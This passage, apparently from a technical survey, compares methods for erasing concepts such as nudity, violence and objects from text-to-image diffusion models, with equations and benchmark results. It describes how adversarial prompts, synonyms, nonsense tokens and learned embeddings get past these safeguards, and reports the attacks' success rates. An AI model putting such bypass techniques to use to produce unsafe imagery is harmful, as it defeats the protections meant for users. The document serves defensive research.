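$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial L(\theta;D_f)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta^*} \ge \gamma,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

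A weight passes if a small change to it would noticeably change the loss on the concept's pictures. Fan and colleagues set the threshold $\gamma$ to the median, so half of the weights pass. The unlearned model is then

$$\theta_u = m\odot(\theta^*+\Delta\theta) + (1-m)\odot\theta^* ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\Delta\theta$ is whatever training adds. Weights outside the mask keep their original values exactly.

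Selective Amnesia also measures how sensitive the model is to each weight, but it uses the measurement to keep important weights from changing, while SalUn uses it to choose which weights to change. A weakness of SalUn's mask is that it is computed only from the forget set. A weight that matters a great deal for every picture will also matter for churches, so the mask will select it.

The next ingredient is what to train toward. For a classifier, the recipe is random labeling: take a photograph of a church, label it "golf ball" and train on that. A generator has the label as an input instead of an output, so Fan and colleagues use the loss

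$$L_{\text{SalUn}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\big\|^2 + \beta\,L(\theta;D_r),$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy picture of the concept and $c'$ is some other condition. The denoiser runs twice on the same noisy church, once with the prompt "church" and once with, say, "golf ball", and training pulls the two predictions together. If it succeeds, the word "church" is no more help in restoring a church than the words "golf ball" are.

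Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the forgetting part of this loss has a floor. Once the two predictions agree, the push stops.

The paper's prose describes the idea a bit differently from the formula. It pairs the forgotten name with a picture that doesn't show the concept, which would be close to Selective Amnesia's surrogate images, while the formula keeps the concept's own pictures and swaps the condition. The weights being trained also appear on both sides of the difference, so the formula alone would allow training to close the gap by changing what the denoiser predicts for "golf ball" rather than for the forgotten name. The retain term works against this because it trains on other pictures with their correct captions.

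SalUn first computes the gradient on the forget set and thresholds it to get the mask. It then fine-tunes on batches from both sets, zeroing the gradient for every weight outside the mask before each step. For the CIFAR-10 model, this took 1,000 iterations, compared with 80,000 for retraining.

#### How much the mask contributes

Fan and colleagues tested the mask by replacing it with a random one. With the random mask, the model sometimes generated noisy images for the label "airplane", and its images of several other classes looked worse. So it matters which weights the mask selects, at least for this small model.

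The number of weights allowed to change also matters. At 90 percent, the airplanes disappeared but picture quality fell, while at 10 percent the model kept drawing airplanes. Half was a reasonable compromise, though Fan and colleagues say it isn't right for every case.

The mask helps some methods much more than others. In a classifier trained to forget a random tenth of its training photographs, adding the mask to random labeling reduced the average gap to a retrained model from 7.15 to 1.15 percentage points. Adding it to gradient ascent only reduced the gap from 4.12 to 4.06. Restricting which weights change seems to help mainly when the loss already moves them in a sensible direction.

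#### Objects and nudity

After forgetting airplanes on CIFAR-10, SalUn had an FID of 11.21, compared with 11.69 for the retrained model and 17.37 for ESD. All three models have a perfect forgetting score in the results table, but according to the accompanying text, SalUn scored 0.84 points lower than ESD.

The larger test used Stable Diffusion and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from the ImageNet photo collection, including churches. Fan and colleagues erased one class at a time, prompted the model with "an image of [class name]" and had a ResNet-50 classify the output. The recovery rate, the share of pictures that the classifier still assigned to the erased class, averaged 0.18 percent for SalUn, 0.60 percent for ESD and 57 percent for Forget-Me-Not, a method that works on cross-attention. For church alone, the rates were 0.4, 1.4 and 76.2 percent. FID on the remaining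 classes averaged 1.22 for SalUn, 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not.

These numbers show that SalUn works on plain prompts, but they're too close to the limit to rank it against ESD. They also depend on how each baseline is run. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, which used nearly the same prompt and type of classifier, the classifier still recognized a church in 54.2 percent of images after ESD had erased the concept, so Fan and colleagues presumably ran ESD more aggressively.

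One of the ten classes, cassette player, hardly tests forgetting. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, found that a classifier recognizes a cassette player in only 6.4 percent of the pictures that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from that name. A method that did nothing would therefore score about 94 percent on forgetting this class, and Forget-Me-Not scored 93.8 percent.

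To erase nudity, Fan and colleagues generated 800 pictures of nude people as the forget set and 800 of clothed people as the retain set, with the clothed prompt as $c'$. They tested with I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that the ESD and Selective Amnesia papers also used. NudeNet detected fewer exposed body parts after SalUn than after ESD or Forget-Me-Not in every category. The biggest improvements over ESD were for male and female breasts.

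The papers' stated aim is to stop the model from producing unwanted content, for example when conditioned on harmful concepts. This aim concerns how the model responds to prompts, which is also what they tested.

### EraseDiff: erasing and preserving as one constrained problem

SalUn adds its forgetting loss and its retain loss, with a fixed weight $\beta$ between them. Wu and colleagues argue that this works poorly because the two goals often push the same weights in opposite directions. During training on the CIFAR-10 airplane task, they measured the angle between each update and the gradients of the two losses. With a weighted sum, updates tended to help one goal and hurt the other, then switch. EraseDiff is designed to find updates that help both.

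Its forgetting loss pairs each noisy picture of the concept with a wrong noise target:

$$M(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|\epsilon_{\text{wrong}} - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\big\|^2 .$$

Wu and colleagues try two kinds of target. One is the denoiser's own prediction under a different condition, as in SalUn. The other is fresh random noise drawn from a uniform distribution, unrelated to the Gaussian noise in the picture. The denoiser can't predict this fresh noise, so it minimizes squared error by outputting the noise's average, which is the same value everywhere. That output doesn't help restore the image, so sampling never produces a picture.

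The ideal would be to find, among all weights that erase as well as possible, the ones that preserve the most:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta;D_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\phi M(\phi).$$

This is a bilevel problem, one optimization nested inside another, and solving it directly is slow and unstable for a large network. Wu and colleagues replace the inner problem with a single number:

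$$G(\theta) = M(\theta) - \min_\phi M(\phi)\;\le\;0 .$$

$G$ measures how far the current weights fall short of the best available erasure. It can't be negative, so the constraint amounts to $G = 0$.

They then work out each update separately. Write $r$ for the gradient of the retain loss. Following $r$ alone would preserve the model's abilities as fast as possible and ignore erasure. EraseDiff looks for the update $\delta$ closest to $r$ that also lowers $G$ at some minimum rate $a>0$:

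$$\min_\delta \tfrac12\|r-\delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla G(\theta)^\top\delta \ge a .$$

This has an exact solution:

$$\delta = r + \lambda\,\nabla G(\theta),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{a-\nabla G(\theta)^\top r}{\|\nabla G(\theta)\|^2}\Big\}.$$

If preserving already erases fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero and the method follows $r$ alone. If the two goals conflict, $\nabla G^\top r$ is negative and $\lambda$ grows until the update makes the required progress on erasure. The algorithm therefore recalculates the weight at every step instead of using a fixed $\beta$. Wu and colleagues set $a=\eta\|\nabla G\|^2$, so $\eta$ controls how strongly the method favors forgetting. In their ablation, raising $\eta$ made picture quality worse.

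EraseDiff estimates $\min_\phi M(\phi)$ at each iteration by copying the current weights, taking $K$ steps of gradient descent on $M$ with the copy, and using the final loss as the minimum. It then computes $\lambda$ and updates the original weights. If the inner descent reached a minimum, the subtracted term would be locally constant and $\nabla G$ would equal $\nabla M$. EraseDiff would then be an unmasked sum of two losses with a self-adjusting weight, which is simpler than the bilevel framing suggests.

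Wu and colleagues also prove that the algorithm stops at a *Pareto optimal* point, meaning that no other weights would improve one of the two losses without worsening the other. The proof assumes that the inner descent reaches its minimum, and it compares the stopping point only with weights in a small neighborhood around it. That is a fairly weak guarantee for a network with many separate minima. Because the guarantee is about the two losses and not the concept itself, a Pareto optimal model can still draw churches.

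#### Airplanes, objects and a fish

On CIFAR-10, the comparison with the rival methods came out mixed.

| Model (airplane erased) | Mean airplane probability | FID, other classes | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 9.63 | – |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.06 | 8.19 | 140 |
| SalUn | 0.07 | 9.16 | 28.2 |
| EraseDiff, another class's prediction as target | 0.24 | 8.66 | 12.7 |
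| EraseDiff, uniform noise as target | 0.22 | 7.61 | 12.7 |

(The paper gives one running time for EraseDiff. The times leave out the preparation that the rivals need, namely the Fisher matrix for Selective Amnesia and the mask for SalUn.)

EraseDiff is fast and keeps picture quality high, but it forgets less than either rival by this measure. The measure may understate how much the version trained toward noise forgets, since classifiers can be unreliable on images without content. Wu and colleagues report that the classifier's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was about 2.02 on these images. A completely undecided classifier with ten classes would reach 2.30. Although FID improved, diversity among the retained classes fell, most of all for the noise version. Wu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the retain set causes some overfitting.

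On Imagenette, EraseDiff left no recognizable churches. Its average recovery rate with a classifier was 0.09 percent, and its FID was 1.11. SalUn's figures, which Wu and colleagues copied from Fan and colleagues, were 0.18 percent and 1.22. The recovery rates differ by about one picture in a thousand.

It left no recognizable tench (a freshwater fish, one of the ten classes) either, according to the classifier. But after looking at the images, Wu and colleagues concede in their limitations that the model may still preserve some characteristics of the class, and they show samples for the prompt "tench" that look somewhat like the fish.

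This admission matters more than small differences between the scores in these tables. A classifier that has to name the main object in a picture does not count a partly drawn fish, so a model can have a recovery rate of zero and still draw the body, scales or usual setting of the erased object.

#### Nudity again

To erase nudity, Wu and colleagues used about 400 generated pictures of nudity and about 400 of clothed people. They trained only the layers outside cross-attention, as in ESD-u. The wrong target was the denoiser's prediction for a photo of a Pokémon.

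On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found less nudity after EraseDiff than after ESD or Selective Amnesia, but SalUn removed more. EraseDiff did better than SalUn on ordinary pictures. When Wu and colleagues generated 30,000 images from everyday captions in the COCO photo collection, EraseDiff's FID was 17.01, compared with 25.06 for SalUn. Some of that advantage came from using Pokémon as the substitute images. With clothed people, which SalUn also used, EraseDiff's FID was 19.55.

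### Scissorhands: resetting weights, then repairing the model

Jing Wu and Mehrtash Harandi, who also worked on EraseDiff, developed a more drastic method in *Scissorhands* (2024). They object to SalUn because it keeps training on the forget set with false labels. Neural networks can memorize randomly labeled data, they argue, so a model might retain information about the images it should forget and associate it with other labels. They propose to destroy the relevant weights first and then repair the model without letting it relearn those images.

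This objection is strongest for classifiers, which learn to output labels. SalUn's loss for generators doesn't teach the denoiser to draw a church under a new name. But the denoiser still receives church pictures and predicts noise for them, so the objection still applies to some extent.

#### Scoring and resetting

To find the weights that matter for the forget set, Wu and Harandi ask how much the loss would change if a given weight were set to zero. Answering this exactly would take one run through the data for every weight, which is hopeless for a network with hundreds of millions of them. A first-order approximation needs only one pass:

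$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_j}\,\theta_j\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single picture. This score is called *connection sensitivity* and comes from research on pruning networks. It differs from SalUn's criterion by the factor $\theta_j$. A weight with a steep gradient but a tiny value gets a low score, because setting it to zero would hardly change it.

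Scissorhands replaces the highest-scoring weights with random values. Wu and Harandi describe these as the top $k$ percent, but in their ablation a larger $k$ resets fewer weights. They recommend a $k$ of at least 0.9 for classifiers, which suggests resetting a tenth of the weights or less. Uniform random values and zeros both worked, but setting the chosen weights to 1 ruined the model.

Like SalUn's mask, the score does not depend on the retain set, so resetting also damages abilities that the model should keep. The next stage has to restore them.

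#### Repairing without relearning

Simply fine-tuning on the retain set could bring the concept back, especially if the two sets look alike. A model that relearns houses and towers has relearned a good part of a church. The repair stage therefore minimizes

$$L(\theta;D_r) - \lambda\,L(\theta;D_f),$$

which combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed number.

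Even this sum can produce a step that makes the model better at the forget set, if the retain term dominates. Scissorhands checks for this at every step. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the whole objective and $g_f$ the gradient of $L(\theta;D_f)$. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive product $g_o^\top g_f$ means that the planned step would lower the loss on the forget set, and the model would be relearning the concept. In that case the algorithm removes the offending component:

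$$g = g_o - \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{g_o^\top g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\Big\}\,g_f .$$

The result, $g$, is the direction closest to $g_o$ that, to first order, doesn't reduce the loss on the forget set. If there was no conflict, $g$ equals $g_o$.

This is nearly the same geometry as EraseDiff's update, but with a different constraint. EraseDiff requires every step to make some progress toward its wrong target, while Scissorhands only requires that no step undo the forgetting, and relies on the reset and the ascent term for the forgetting itself. When a CIFAR-10 classifier had to forget a tenth of its training photographs, its accuracy on them was 98.1 percent without the projection and 95.4 percent with it, which is closer to the 94.8 percent scored by a classifier that had never trained on them.

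#### What the experiments support

Most of the evidence for Scissorhands comes from classifiers. On CIFAR-100, again with a tenth of the photographs to forget, SalUn's classifier scored 88.6 percent on those photographs and Scissorhands' scored 68.8. The retrained classifier scored 75.1, so SalUn forgot too little and Scissorhands too much. Scissorhands was closer to the retrained classifier on the average of all the measures.

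Wu and Harandi also measured how long classifiers took to relearn the forgotten photographs. SalUn's CIFAR-10 classifier regained its original accuracy after about 24 passes through the data, while the Scissorhands classifier hadn't done so after 200. Scissorhands may have forgotten the photographs more deeply, but its random resets might also slow down learning of any kind. The comparison doesn't include a classifier that had never seen the photographs, which is needed to distinguish these explanations. The classifiers also only had to forget a random tenth of the photographs, while other pictures of the same classes remained, which is quite different from forgetting what a church is.

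The evidence for Stable Diffusion is thinner. Wu and Harandi erased nudity using about 400 generated pictures of it and 400 of clothed people. When prompts explicitly named nudity, NudeNet detected no sensitive content after either Scissorhands or SalUn. On the I2P prompts, SalUn led to fewer detections of the most sensitive body parts, and Scissorhands to fewer detections of exposed feet. Many of the detections were wrong. Of the nine pictures NudeNet flagged for exposed female breasts after Scissorhands, seven showed none. On Imagenette, the classifier did not detect the erased class after either method, and the FID was 1.09 for Scissorhands and 1.49 for SalUn.

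The EraseDiff and Scissorhands papers both evaluated ordinary pictures generated from COCO captions after removing nudity from the model. They list identical scores for SalUn, so their results can probably go in the same table. A higher CLIP score means that a picture matches its caption better.

| Model after erasing nudity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.76 | 30.33 |
| EraseDiff | 17.01 | 30.58 |
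| Scissorhands | 19.45 | 30.73 |
| SalUn | 25.06 | 28.91 |
| Selective Amnesia | 25.58 | 31.03 |

SalUn removed nudity most thoroughly, but its ordinary pictures match their captions worst. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the method and how much to the settings its users chose, because every method here has a setting that balances removal against image quality, and none of these papers plotted the full trade-off for each method on Stable Diffusion.

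Wu and Harandi list incomplete erasure among the limitations of Scissorhands, even though the method begins by destroying weights. They also say that balancing forgetting against picture quality remains difficult.

### Task vectors: learning the concept better, then subtracting

Pham and colleagues get around the missing ceiling in gradient ascent by training in the opposite direction. They first make the model *better* at the concept, by fine-tuning the denoiser on pictures of it, and call the resulting weights $\theta_{ft}$. The difference $\tau=\theta_{ft}-\theta^*$ is the *task vector*. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

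$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \alpha\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta^*).$$

After a single step of fine-tuning, this would be exactly gradient ascent, since $\theta_{ft}-\theta^*$ would be a small step down the gradient and subtracting it would be a step up. With many steps, the two methods differ. Fine-tuning heads toward a minimum of the loss, so the displacement stays moderate, and $\alpha$ determines how far to move in the opposite direction. There is no theory showing that reversing the weight change from learning churches makes a model forget them, and Pham and colleagues admit that nobody knows exactly when the method will work.

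The forget set can be tiny. The task vector experiment used 15 generated pictures and 15 real ones from an image search, with 1,000 training steps. Unlike the other methods here, it gave every picture an empty caption. The aim was to erase the concept without depending on any particular prompt.

Pham and colleagues tested this idea on a toy model that draws handwritten digits, with zero as the digit to forget. Its "prompt" is a list of eight numbers, so they could search the space of prompts by trying every combination of a few evenly spaced values. Even six values per position give 1,679,616 combinations. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model to draw the other nine digits whenever it received the prompt for zero.

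Given the usual prompt for zero, the model drew a recognizable zero 98.2 percent of the time before erasure, 1.4 percent after fine-tuning and 0.4 percent after task-vector erasure. But the search found other prompts that made the fine-tuned model draw zeros with very high probability, while the task-vector model's probability stayed much lower throughout. The model is very small, but few experiments in this field come so close to trying every possible prompt.

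On Stable Diffusion, task vectors work less well when the prompt names the concept. A classifier found the erased object in 10.8 percent of the pictures on average, down from 77.9 percent before erasure. The rate was 12.4 percent for churches and 26.1 percent for French horns. In the same comparison, the average was 0.2 percent for ESD and 2.9 percent for UCE. Lu and colleagues later reduced the rate for task vectors to 2.2 percent with 500 pictures per concept and $\alpha=1.75$.

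Choosing $\alpha$ is the main practical difficulty. A large value erases more robustly but harms unrelated concepts. Pham and colleagues therefore collect many different text inputs that make the original model draw the concept, and raise $\alpha$ until none of them works well. They also found that leaving some blocks of the denoiser unedited better preserves the model's other abilities, though the best choice of blocks differs between concepts.

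### The methods side by side

The picture counts below come from the Stable Diffusion experiments, and for SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands from the nudity experiments in particular.

| Method | Training pictures | Target for pictures of the concept | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 500 generated pictures of the concept | None; the error just has to grow | Any |
| SalUn | 800 generated pictures of the concept, 800 to retain | The denoiser's prediction under another condition | The half with the largest gradients on the forget set |
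| EraseDiff | About 400 generated pictures of the concept, 400 to retain | The prediction under another condition, or uniform noise | Any; for nudity, only layers outside cross-attention |
| Scissorhands | About 400 generated pictures of the concept, 400 to retain | None; the error must not shrink | Resets the highest-scoring weights, then trains all of them |
| Task vectors | 15 generated and 15 real pictures of the concept | The true noise, followed by subtraction of what the model learned | The whole denoiser, or selected blocks |

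## The case that unlearning from images goes deeper than unlearning from words

A concept usually has a recognizable look, however many ways there are to name it. Someone who wants a nude picture can prompt with a synonym, an adult film actor's name, or a nonsense string that the text encoder places near the forbidden word. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can anticipate all these prompts. It also argues that text-keyed erasure makes a model respond as if it didn't understand the request, but leaves the visual concept in the weights. Training the model to give images of the concept a low likelihood should instead prevent any prompt from producing them.

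Let $X$ be the set of pictures that show the concept. An attacker looks for a text condition $c$ that makes $P_\theta(X\mid c)$ large. ESD lowers this probability for one $c$, so the attacker can still search the others. Image training is supposed to lower it for every $c$ at once.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, tested whether more words would solve the problem. They used ESD to erase nudity with lists of one, four, seven and ten words, then attacked each model with optimized prompts. The attacks succeeded 76, 58, 38 and 30 percent of the time, as measured by NudeNet. Each longer list helped, and FID rose only from 17.3 to 17.8, so these results only weakly support their claim that progress plateaus and picture quality suffers. A stronger argument against relying on word lists is their observation that some prompts produced nudity because of an unrelated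 word, which no list of related words would include.

### Pairs that differ only in the concept

Unlearning a picture, unlike unlearning a word, can remove more than the intended concept. A picture of a nude woman in a forest also shows a woman and a forest, and a model trained to avoid the whole picture may forget them along with the nudity. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) therefore trains on pairs of pictures. Here, the second picture would keep the woman and the forest but add clothes, so that the model learns to forget the nudity and keep the rest.

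Changing "naked" to "dressed" in the prompt and generating again often changes the rest of the scene too. Park and colleagues use SDEdit instead. They add some noise to the nude picture, then denoise it with guidance toward "dressed" and away from "naked", which keeps the coarse layout. They check both pictures with NudeNet and regenerate any that fail. They made 256 pairs, although 64 worked about as well.

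Violence was harder to erase because it can look many different ways. The researchers split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a separate set of weight changes for each, and merged them. The defense was still less complete than for nudity, which they attribute to violence being more abstract and complex. So the argument from appearance is strongest for concepts that look much the same in every picture.

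### The preference loss

DUO treats each pair as a preference: the dressed picture $x^+$ should win against the nude picture $x^-$. Suppose a reward $r(x)$ scores pictures, and the probability that $x^+$ wins is $\sigma(r(x^+)-r(x^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model should earn a high reward without moving far from the original, with $\beta$ setting the penalty for moving. The best distribution under these terms is

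$$P_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\theta^*}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the distribution that ESD aims for. With $r(x)=-\beta\eta\log P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$, the two are identical. So the methods can share an ideal and still differ in how they pursue it: ESD uses the concept's name to work out which pictures to make less likely, and DUO uses the pairs.

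*Direct preference optimization*, a technique from language models, avoids training a separate reward model. It solves the equation above for $r$ and substitutes the result into the preference probability, where $Z$ cancels. Errors in noise prediction stand in for the likelihoods that remain. Define

$$\Delta_\theta(z_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\|^2 ,$$

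which measures how much worse the edited denoiser is than the original at restoring a given picture. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(z_t^+)-\Delta_\theta(z_t^-)\big]\Big).$$

(The DUO paper prints a plus sign inside the term for the nude picture, but its explanation treats that term as a difference too.)

Training makes the denoiser better at restoring clothed images and worse at restoring nude ones. Once the gap is wide, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and the gradient fades, so DUO has a stopping point that plain gradient ascent lacks. A larger $\beta$ makes it stop sooner. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss becomes a mix of gradient descent on the clothed image and gradient ascent on the nude one, and the model's generated images get worse.

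The formula doesn't guarantee that nude pictures become unlikely. It depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can widen that difference partly by making the model better at dressed pictures. Raising the noise error can also fail to remove a concept, as Heng and Soh had found.

The penalty built into the loss didn't preserve enough of the model's other abilities, so Park and colleagues added an output-preservation term:

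$$L_{\text{DUO}}=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T,T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_T,T)\|^2 ,$$

where $z_T$ is pure noise. They apply the new term only at this noisiest level, because at lower levels it could interfere with forgetting. Without it, at small $\beta$, pictures for everyday captions became unrecognizable. But the term also sits a little awkwardly with the claim of depth, because removal from the weights should show most at high noise levels, and DUO tries to keep the prediction at the highest one unchanged.

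DUO leaves the cross-attention layers alone, to reduce its dependence on text.

### Results against adversarial prompts

Park and colleagues compared DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and SPM, a text-keyed method that adds small adapters to the model. Two of the attacks, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, search for wordings without access to the model's weights. A third, Concept Inversion, uses the weights to learn a new text token from unsafe pictures. They counted a defense as successful if NudeNet found none of four kinds of exposed body parts.

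DUO succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time against all three attacks, which got past the text-keyed methods much more often. It changed ordinary pictures about as little as SPM did. On everyday captions, DUO had an FID of 13.59 or 13.65, depending on its strength, compared with 13.52 for the original model and between 13.95 and 14.07 for the three rivals. It also had the best trade-off against UnlearnDiffAtk, another attack that uses the model's weights. The researchers also applied DUO to the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where FID improved slightly.

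Under Concept Inversion, the model produced completely corrupted pictures instead of the dressed people seen in the other outputs. Park and colleagues found it hard to block a learned token unless the result was far from any realistic picture, and they infer that a defense against such attacks has to remove the internal features completely. They may be right, but a model that breaks down near the concept would get the same score, since NudeNet finds no nudity in a ruined picture.

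### Carrying the idea over to few-step models

Many image generators now produce a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more, because their makers have *distilled* a slower model into a faster one. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that DUO's loss transfers poorly to these models. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the predicted picture, so either can serve as a proxy for likelihood. Some distilled models compute the finished picture with a different formula, so the two errors are no longer proportional.

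Their method, CePU, keeps the preference loss and replaces the error inside it. Let $f_\theta(z_t)$ be the finished picture that the model predicts from $z_t$, and let $z_s$ be a slightly less noisy version of the same picture, made with the same noise. CePU uses

$$\Delta^{C}_\theta=\|f_\theta(z_t)-f_\theta(z_s)\|^2-\|f_{\theta^*}(z_t)-f_{\theta^*}(z_s)\|^2 .$$

A few-step model works well only if its predictions agree from one noise level to the next. CePU trains the model's predictions to agree for the preferred picture and disagree for the unwanted one. A second term keeps the predictions close to the original model's when preferred pictures are paired with their own prompts.

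The differences between neighboring levels add up to the total error in the finished picture, so if each one is small, the total is small. But a small total can also come from large differences that cancel out. Patel and colleagues drop the terms that would account for this and call their reward a heuristic with no guaranteed sign. They also score both pictures under the prompt that names the unwanted concept, so the name is part of the training signal again.

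The nudity evaluation used six sets of adversarial or suggestive prompts, none seen in training, and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. LPIPS measures how much ordinary pictures changed, and lower scores are better.

| Method | DreamShaper-V8-LCM: detections | LPIPS | SD-Turbo: detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| UCE | 922 | 0.192 | 533 | 0.077 |
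| ESD-u | 648 | 0.274 | 33 | 0.479 |
| ESD, all layers | 225 | 0.287 | 284 | 0.089 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

On each model, one version of ESD removed more nudity than DUO did, but it changed ordinary pictures more than five times as much. The main advantage of training on pairs here is that it removes nudity more selectively.

The results for celebrities are similar. After CePU, DUO, ESD or UCE erased Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, the GIPHY detector no longer recognized her. The detector still recognized other celebrities in 55 percent of their pictures after CePU, compared with 26 percent after DUO or UCE and 68 percent before erasure. On an older version of DreamShaper, however, CePU left Jolie recognizable in 19 percent of the pictures, while ESD and UCE left her recognizable in none.

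The method suits objects less well than nudity, because a nude person has an obvious dressed counterpart while a church has no standard replacement. Patel and colleagues therefore drop the preferred picture from the preference term and only push the model away from the unwanted one. Across the ten Imagenette classes, a classifier's recognition of the erased class fell from 64 percent to zero with CePU and to 1.4 percent with ESD-u. Recognition of the other nine classes fell from 62 percent to 61 percent with CePU and to 37 percent with ESD-u. Church is a weak test here because the classifier recognized a church in only 18 percent of the unedited model's church images.

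### SafeGen: teaching the model to cover the body

*SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the idea that nude pictures resemble one another more than the prompts used to generate them do. It trains only the self-attention layers, which take no text, and gives the denoiser an empty prompt throughout. It uses 100 triples, each containing a nude photograph, the same photograph with a thick mosaic over the body, and an ordinary photograph of people.

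Simplified to a single noise level, the forgetting loss is

$$L_{\text{mosaic}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{n},t,\varnothing)-(\epsilon+z_t^{n}-z_t^{m})\big\|^2 ,$$

where $n$ marks the nude picture and $m$ the mosaic. Both receive the same noise, so $z_t^{n}-z_t^{m}$ contains only the difference between the uncovered and covered body. The denoiser learns to treat this difference as more noise to remove, and so arrives at the mosaic. The ordinary photographs go through the usual training loss.

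SafeGen probably works because the prompted and null-prompt runs share self-attention weights, so training with an empty prompt changes the prompted prediction too. The paper's explanation, that the null-prompt run helps determine every picture whatever the prompt, can't be the full one. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler subtracts 6.5 times the null-prompt prediction from 7.5 times the prompted one, so changing the null-prompt prediction alone would push pictures away from the mosaic.

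SafeGen's original results were very good. Li, Yang and colleagues measured how far NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell relative to Stable Diffusion 1.4. On two sets of SneakyPrompt attacks, the count fell by about 98 percent with SafeGen and 84 to 85 percent with ESD. On the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, it fell by 92.7 percent with SafeGen and 63.9 percent with ESD. On 56,000 captions describing pornographic pictures, SafeGen cut the count by 99.4 percent, from 4,533 to 27, while ESD cut it by 74.4 percent. FID on everyday captions barely changed, from 20.05 to 20.31. However, NudeNet counts only *exposed* parts, so the score can't distinguish a model that has lost its representation of nude bodies from one that still has it and uses it to place a mosaic over them.

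Outside tests have been less favorable to SafeGen. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports reductions of 59 to 92 percent for it on several adversarial sets. A comparison in *AEGIS* (2026) counted exposed body parts in NudeNet's categories and found 252 for the unedited model, 139 for ESD-u, 51 for UCE and 44 for SafeGen. Receler, which *AEGIS* groups with ESD and UCE as tied to specific triggers, had 20, so image training isn't the only way to resist reworded prompts.

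### Adding pictures to a text-keyed method

Co-Erasing, a method by Li, Xu and colleagues, combines words and pictures. It keeps ESD's objective but conditions on a generated picture of a church as well as the word "church". The picture enters as an image prompt through extra cross-attention layers, which the researchers remove after training. Since a church picture usually contains other things, a refinement step uses the word to select the relevant features. In their example, it emphasizes the cross and the Gothic windows and ignores the trees.

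For nudity, adding pictures cut the success rate of optimized prompts, as judged by NudeNet, from 76 to 33 percent, but worsened FID from 17.3 to 23.0. With refinement, the success rate was 17 percent and FID was 18.8. Without refinement, the pictures did worse on both measures than giving ESD ten words. Pictures generated by the model worked better than real ones, which left a success rate of 34 percent.

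The church results help separate the effect of training on images from that of better training on text. As measured with a CLIP model, optimized prompts recovered a church 60 percent of the time after ESD and 6 percent after Co-Erasing. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts and uses no images, also reached 6 percent. But AdvUnlearn and Co-Erasing differed when the attacker could supply a learned embedding, which need not correspond to any real word. The recovery rates were then 82 percent for ESD, 36 percent for AdvUnlearn and 16 percent for Co-Erasing.

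Results from a successor, TICoE, suggest that varied wording matters at least as much as images. The method, described in *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), combines blends of many phrases for a concept with features from reference pictures at several scales. After TICoE erased guns, an optimized attack succeeded in 2 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for Co-Erasing and 20 percent for ESD. Removing the multi-scale picture features from TICoE raised the attack's success rate to 16 percent, and removing the blended phrases raised it to 38 percent.

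### Things that look alike

Suppressing the look of one thing may also impair a model's ability to draw other things that look similar. Park and colleagues name this as a limitation of DUO and suggest adding pairs that include similar concepts in future work. They tested whether a model that had unlearned violence, and therefore blood, could still draw ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. For one of these foods, the average change measured by LPIPS was 0.18 or 0.28 after DUO, depending on its strength, compared with 0.58 after ESD and 0.11 after SPM.

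The damage to other concepts can be much worse. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that after Co-Erasing removed guns, the preservation score for cameras fell from 92.5 to 39.7 percent, and for umbrellas from 96.3 to 55.6 percent. ESD left cameras at 68.3 percent. Removing tench with Co-Erasing cut the score for goldfish from 98.2 to 48.2 percent. TICoE kept all of these scores above 92 percent, so a method that trains with pictures can avoid most of this damage. Still, the camera result makes the attack scores harder to interpret, because a model that has trouble drawing anything gun-shaped will also resist attacks that prompt it for guns.

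### From hostile text to pictures

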